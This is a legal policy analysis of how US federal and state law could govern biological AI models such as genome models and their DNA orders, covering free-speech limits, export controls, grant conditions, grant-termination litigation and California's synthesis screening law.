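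In 2000, another appeals court decided *Junger v. Daley*, which is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The court agreed that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government may regulate this function if it has a substantial interest and does not burden speech much more than necessary. In 2001, a third court used similar reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

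The code that trains a genome model fits these cases well, and so does a paper explaining how the model works. The weights are a harder case because nobody can read the 40 billion numbers in Evo 2 and learn an idea directly from them. The government would therefore say they are closer to a machine than to an essay. A developer could answer that scientists study, compare and alter weights in their research, and that laboratories publish them to share their results. No appeals court has settled the question. Judges would most likely give weights some protection, then ask how serious the danger was and how narrow the rule was.

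That approach would favor a rule aimed at a demonstrated ability over a ban on all large biological models. The government would need evidence that a particular model could help someone make a dangerous agent. The tests for this are still immature, and a weak test would create legal problems as well as scientific ones.

In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which is a precedent for blocking dangerous information before publication. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, but Congress has passed no comparable law for biology.

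The free-speech argument is much weaker against a requirement to file a confidential report. Companies can object to being made to speak, but they routinely give the government facts about their products, and a report does not prevent anyone from publishing. The argument would also give little protection to a company that wanted to sell private access to a foreign army.

### What an order could require

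Suppose a president learns that an investor-funded start-up is about to post the weights of a powerful genome model. The start-up has no federal grants or contracts and no foreign customers. An executive order could probably require it to answer questions. To block the release, the government would have to treat posting the weights as an export, deal with the exemptions for published work and research, and then defend the decision against a free-speech challenge, and the start-up might publish before the government's lawyers had finished this work.

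| Demand | Best legal basis | Would it probably hold up in court? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a model | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Yes for basic facts about the model and its security; less certain for continuing reports on safety tests | The Act expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it |
| Test a model before release | Federal purchasing power | Yes for models sold to the government; probably not for others | Developers that sell the government nothing |
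| Withhold a model from export | Export Control Reform Act; emergency powers for named foreign parties | Yes for sending private weights abroad; uncertain for online access | Published weights, and research meant for publication |
| Stop training or domestic release | No general statute | Probably not, although an export letter can have the same effect for a time | Nearly every private developer |

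## How far do funding conditions bind universities and state-funded developers?

An investor-funded start-up can turn down federal money and the terms that come with it. Few research universities can afford to, so grant terms give the federal government more control over academic developers of biological models than over private ones. The July 2026 research policy and the November 2026 DNA screening policy (NSTM-6) both work mainly through such terms. But the Constitution limits the conditions the government may attach to its money, and an agency also needs authority from Congress to impose them. States and their universities have some protections that private institutions lack.

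### How a grant term becomes binding

A grant works much like a contract. Congress provides the money and authorizes an agency to award it. The agency then invites applications in a public notice. *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2026) explains that the notice must describe the program's goals and the agency's funding priorities. The winning institution receives an award document with the terms attached and usually accepts them by drawing the first payment. The university is the party to the agreement, even though a scientist wrote the application, and it must pass many of the terms on to any partner that does part of the work.

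A White House policy binds only the agencies until its terms appear in awards. NIH usually pays for long projects in yearly installments and can attach new terms to each installment, so the July policy could cover many existing projects within about a year of the January 2027 deadline. How agencies will treat existing awards is an open question, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026).

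### What the government may ask for

The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal funding to states clearly, because a state cannot knowingly agree to a condition that it has no way of discovering. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities argued that a federal funding law entitled them to better treatment. The Court disagreed because Congress had not said unambiguously that a state took on that duty by accepting the money.

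A condition must also relate to the purpose of the money, but this test is easy to pass. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a law that withheld 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court upheld the law because a higher drinking age makes roads safer.

A funding condition must leave a state a real choice. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 threatened states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which was more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that threat coercive. South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Private universities cannot use this argument, because the rule exists to protect states.

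The First Amendment limits the government's control over what a funding recipient says outside the funded program. The government had required groups that received its funding for HIV work abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 for the groups. It held that the government could choose what its money paid for but could not make recipients profess a belief as their own.

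Finally, an agency can impose a condition only if Congress has given it the power. In January 2026, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, ruled against NIH on similar grounds after the agency tried to limit the overhead costs it pays on grants to a flat 15 percent. The NIH guidance that set the limit broke the health department's own regulations and undercut Congress's efforts to protect the rates that universities had negotiated, according to Nonprofit Issues' *First Circuit affirms NIH stoppages*.

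### The duty to report research that others fund

The July policy's most debatable term requires institutions that receive federal life sciences money to examine and report research that others fund. Suppose a foundation pays a state university laboratory to change which animals a virus can infect. If the project met the policy's definitions and the university did not report it, the university could lose its federal life sciences grants, even though no federal money went into the project.

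The government has a good case for this duty. The university agrees to it in return for the money, and the duty relates to what the money is for. An agency that pays for virus research on a campus has reason to care about a dangerous virus in the laboratory next door, which may share staff, freezers and a safety committee with the one it funds. The policy does not forbid the foundation's project.

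There are also precedents for funding conditions that apply across an institution. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA have long covered all such research at an institution that gets any NIH money for it, whoever pays for the particular project. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cuts off federal money to a whole university if one part of it, such as the law school, turns military recruiters away.

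The best argument against the duty is that Congress wrote the recruiter law but has not clearly authorized this duty. The July policy relies on a 2022 statute that requires OSTP to set a policy for pathogen research proposed for federal funding. The statute has no equally clear provision for research that a foundation pays for.

The history of Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, helps the challengers. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Title IX covered only the program that received federal money. Congress had to pass another statute in 1988 to extend it to the whole institution. A university could argue that an agency cannot extend funding conditions in the same way with a policy document.

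The university could also object that the policy doesn't give clear notice of what it requires. Baer points out that it tells institutions to evaluate all their research but doesn't specify when, how thoroughly or with what records. The policy also leaves unclear whether affiliated hospitals and separately incorporated research foundations count as part of the institution.

The other objections are weaker. Reporting facts about an experiment is very different from pledging to oppose prostitution, and altering a virus is conduct rather than speech. A state could call the threatened penalty coercive, but much less money is at stake than in the Medicaid case. The University of California receives roughly $4 billion a year in total federal research funding, equal to a little over 1 percent of the state's budget.

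A court would probably uphold the duty to examine and report once the award terms explain it properly, because it requires recipients only to provide information. The penalty is more open to challenge, since a university could lose every life sciences grant for up to five years over one unreported project that the government did not fund. A term that prohibited a foundation-funded project would be even more open to challenge.

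The same reasoning applies to biological models. An agency could, if Congress has given it enough authority over its grants, require a laboratory to test any model it trains with a federal grant before publishing the weights, because that condition would define what the government is paying for. A condition that stopped the whole university from publishing models trained with other funding would be much harder to defend. Publishing a model may count as speech, and if it does, the condition would control what the university says outside the funded program, as the pledge on prostitution did.

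### How the government enforces a term

An agency can end an award when the recipient breaks its terms. But under the government-wide grant rules, it must first decide that extra conditions would not fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. The July policy refers to "immediate revocation" but also requires penalties to be consistent with existing law. A university that forgot to report one project could therefore ask for a corrective plan before it lost anything.

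The government's general rules on excluding people and institutions from its programs also require notice and a chance to respond. Under those rules, an exclusion should normally last no more than three years, although officials can impose a longer one. An agency that wanted to impose the policy's full five years would have to explain why the case was serious enough.

The False Claims Act also lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of any money recovered. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case over falsified research data in grant applications and reports. Joseph Thomas, the former Duke laboratory analyst who brought the case, received $33.75 million.

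Under the July policy, recipients confirm that compliance is material to payment. That confirmation will help the government in such suits, but it won't settle whether compliance is material. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a requirement is not material just because the government labels it a condition of payment. Courts also look at what the government does when it learns of a violation, so a university could defend itself by showing that agencies routinely kept paying universities that filed late or careless attestations.

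Whistleblowers have much less power over public universities than over private ones. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state agency of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federal grants. The Supreme Court held that a private person cannot sue a state or a state agency under the False Claims Act, because the statute allows suits only against a "person" and a state is not one. Lower courts generally treat state universities as part of the state.

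If scientists at Stanford and Berkeley each signed a false statement that a project raised no concerns, a colleague could sue Stanford, which is private, under the False Claims Act, but almost certainly not the University of California, which is a state institution. Courts have let whistleblowers sue state employees personally, so the Berkeley scientist would still be at risk, though a scientist can pay far less than a university. The Supreme Court left open whether the federal government itself can use the Act against a state.

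The federal government can still end a public university's awards and exclude it from new ones. But it will have to find more violations itself, because employees cannot win a financial reward by suing the university. The random audits that the July policy allows are therefore especially important at public institutions.

### Which court hears a dispute over a grant

The Trump administration ended many research grants in 2025, and the lawsuits have determined where a university can challenge a termination. Contract claims against the government generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation* explains that Congress created this court for private parties seeking money damages from the government. Ordinary federal district courts can block a policy or order an agency to act.

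NIH ended hundreds of grants on topics the administration disfavored, and a district judge ruled that both the terminations and the guidance behind them were unlawful. In August 2025 the Supreme Court put the ruling on the terminations on hold because such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, but it left the ruling against the guidance in place. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on both points. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court stays district court order vacating NIH grant terminations* describes the Court's concern that the government could not recover money paid out under a mistaken ruling.

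The First Circuit followed Barrett's distinction in the overhead case, according to Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit affirms a lower court decision permanently vacating and prohibiting NIH* (2026). In practice, a dispute now goes to one court or the other depending on what the institution is challenging:

| What the institution challenges | Where it probably has to sue |
|---|---|
| The decision to end its award, as badly reasoned or a breach of the terms | Court of Federal Claims |
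| An agency-wide grant policy | District court |
| The end of an award as punishment for a viewpoint | District court |
| A grant rule that an agency is likely to misuse in future | District court |

A university that considers the July policy's reporting duty unlawful should challenge the policy in a district court, preferably before an agency ends any of its awards. After that, it may have to sue in a court that can order payment but generally cannot restore the award.

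The damages are also uncertain. Bob Wagman, president of the claims court's bar association, said in January 2026 that, as far as he knew, the court had not yet decided what damages a university could win over a research grant (Bracewell, 2026). Researchers cannot sue in that court themselves, because the university is the party to the grant.

States have also had difficulty getting federal grant money back through the district courts. In March 2026 the First Circuit found the administration's 2025 pause on federal grants "arbitrary and capricious" but held that the district court could not order the government to pay the states the withheld money, according to Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). In June a federal district judge dismissed the main claims in *Arizona v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a suit over canceled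 environmental grants, because those claims were contractual.

Constitutional claims have done better. The National Law Review reports that in September 2025 a district judge kept jurisdiction over Harvard's free-speech and civil rights claims concerning $2.2 billion in grants, but ruled that claims that the terminations were arbitrary belonged in the claims court. On appeal, the First Circuit's judges seemed to think Harvard had sued in the right court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

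The most important ruling for public universities is the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). Six University of California researchers sued after three agencies ended their grants by form letter. One of them, the National Science Foundation, had identified grants to end "through keyword searches and analytics". The appeals court held that the government may close a whole program but probably may not end individual grants within it because of the views they seem to express. It left in place an order restoring those grants.

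The researchers also argued that the form letters gave no real explanation. The court declined to hear that claim because it considered it contractual, even though the claims court may refuse to hear researchers who are not parties to the grants. Judge Morgan Christen wrote separately that the law does not guarantee that a federal court will hear every such plaintiff. A scientist whose project an agency stops by mistake may therefore have no remedy unless the university sues.

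On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, with no noted dissent, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reported that roughly a billion dollars in grants was at stake. The refusal leaves the ruling binding in nine western states but sets no national precedent.

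*Thakur* would be little help to a virologist whose experiment an agency considers too dangerous, because the agency objects to the experiment rather than to an opinion. It would be more useful to a laboratory that lost a grant for publicly arguing that biological models should be open.

### When priorities change after an award

A July 2026 ruling protects universities against a different risk, that an agency will end a grant because its priorities have changed. Federal grant rules let an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia asked a judge whether this covers priorities adopted after the award. They had at least 1,180 active grants worth more than $5.3 billion.

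Judge Indira Talwani of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts ruled that it does not. Under the rules, agencies must announce their goals and priorities before anyone applies, which would be pointless if an agency could replace them the next day. The judge also found the states' argument from *Pennhurst* stronger than the government's reply that the clause had been in the regulations all along.

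Suppose an agency is paying a state university to build an open genome model, and a new administration decides that such models should stay private. Under this ruling, the agency could not end the award for that reason alone. It could still change its next call for applications, add terms at renewal, or act if the university broke a term it had already accepted.

The protection may not last. On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed changes to the grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The changes would let an agency end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest", as the law firm Wiley quotes the proposal in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*. Dorsey's *Court limits termination of existing grants* notes that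 the changes could, if adopted, limit the ruling's effect on grants made under the new rules.

A rule that let federal agencies end grants whenever their priorities changed would make it easier to stop a dangerous project quickly. But it would also give universities less reason to spend money on complying with federal biosecurity terms, since they could lose their grants even if they complied.

### What Washington cannot order a state to do

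Neither Congress nor the president can order a state to run a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the same principle to state legislatures and struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting.

The federal government could not make California's health department inspect laboratories that train biological models, or make Texas pass a law on DNA screening. It could offer money to states that agreed to take such steps, within the limits on funding conditions.

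This rule does not exempt a state's own laboratories from federal law. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a federal privacy law that applied to state motor vehicle departments, partly because the law also regulated private sellers of the same data. The Select Agent rules already apply to a state laboratory that holds a listed pathogen. If Congress required every buyer of synthetic DNA to use a supplier that screens, a state institute would have to comply.

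A state institute without federal money has no federal screening duties because Congress, which has the power to impose them, has not done so. An executive order cannot impose them through grant terms, since the institute has no federal grant.

### What a state can require of its own institutions

A state can give orders to its own agencies, decide what its universities may buy and attach terms to its research grants. The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, for example, spends state bond money on stem cell research and sets ethical standards for the laboratories it funds. A state could similarly require anyone who trains a biological model with state money or on a state-funded computing cluster to test the model before release.

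California has made limited use of its power over public universities to influence how they buy synthetic DNA. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1963* (2022) requires the California State University to write guidance on buying synthetic genes and synthesis machines from suppliers that guard against misuse. It only "requests" the same of the University of California, because the state constitution gives that university considerable independence from the legislature. Both systems were to consider including the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's criteria in their guidance.

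The University of California followed the legislature's request by issuing a purchasing memo with a sample attestation form on April 26, 2023, and the two systems keep a shared document on suppliers, according to the Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But AB 1963 calls for guidance, sets no penalty for a laboratory that ignores it, and does not cover AI models.

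A newer California law is much stronger. Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on September 30, 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864*, 2026). Companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in California, or sell them to customers there, will have to follow the 2024 federal screening framework and publicly attest that they do. The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, or about $1.8 million over a year. The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

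Unlike NSTM-6, AB 1864 applies whoever the buyer is. A supplier that sells DNA to a start-up in San Francisco will have to screen the order even if the start-up has never had a federal grant. The law places no duties on customers, so a laboratory that buys from a careless supplier does not violate it.

The California law's weakness is that it relies on the framework that the White House replaced five weeks later, under which suppliers vouch for themselves. It also does not adopt any later federal version unless the legislature amends it. A company that serves both federally funded and Californian customers will therefore need to satisfy two sets of rules, though the framework's stricter terms start to apply in California on October 13, 2027, only two days after the federal phase-in ends.

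### Six developers compared

Suppose six organizations each train the same genome model, publish the weights and then order DNA to build one of its designs. The Select Agent rules and the ban on biological weapons apply to all six. In California, AB 1864 will also require the supplier to screen all of these orders. The table shows what else applies.

| Developer | What binds the model | What binds the DNA order |
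|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a federal life sciences grant | No duty to test it or withhold it; the grant cannot support work that involves an entity of concern | Certified suppliers only, from October 2027; no federal money to build a design if that would be dangerous gain-of-function research |
| State-funded project at a university with federal grants | The state's grant terms; the university must check the project against the July policy | Probably certified suppliers only; the university must report dangerous gain-of-function research but need not stop it |
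| State institute with no federal money | State law and the state's grant terms | No federal duty on the buyer; any purchasing rule the state sets |
| Philanthropic institute with no federal money | The donor's terms and the institute's own promises | No duty on the buyer |
| Investor-funded start-up | No federal duty; state laws only if it passes their thresholds | No duty on the buyer |
| AI company with federal contracts | The contract's terms; California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act if it is large enough | No duty on the buyer, unless it also takes federal life sciences money |

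The second row is marked "probably" because the federal rule changed. The 2024 framework covered purchases with federal life sciences money, so a scientist with a separate state grant could use that grant to buy from another supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes NSTM-6 as a rule for recipients of federal money, which suggests that it covers all their purchases. Agencies will have to clarify in their award terms whether it does. Most universities will probably use certified suppliers for everything, to avoid tracking which grant paid for each order.

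An AI company that contracts with an agency to design proteins would probably trigger the July policy, because the U.S. government applies the policy's enforcement terms to life sciences research contracts as well as grants. Selling the agency a chatbot for office work would not trigger it.

The same scientists may also fall into more than one row. The Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2, is a philanthropic institute that partners with Stanford and two University of California campuses, and many of its senior scientists hold university posts. Stanford would have to examine work done in its own laboratories, but it is less clear whether it must examine its professors' work at the institute. The agencies could clarify this in their guidance.

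A grant's terms do not bind the people who download a model after the grantee publishes it. An agency could partly close this gap by requiring grantees to release their models under a license that forbids dangerous uses and requires users to have their DNA orders screened. The license would bind later users by contract, including companies that have never taken federal money, but enforcing it would require someone to notice a violation and be willing to sue.
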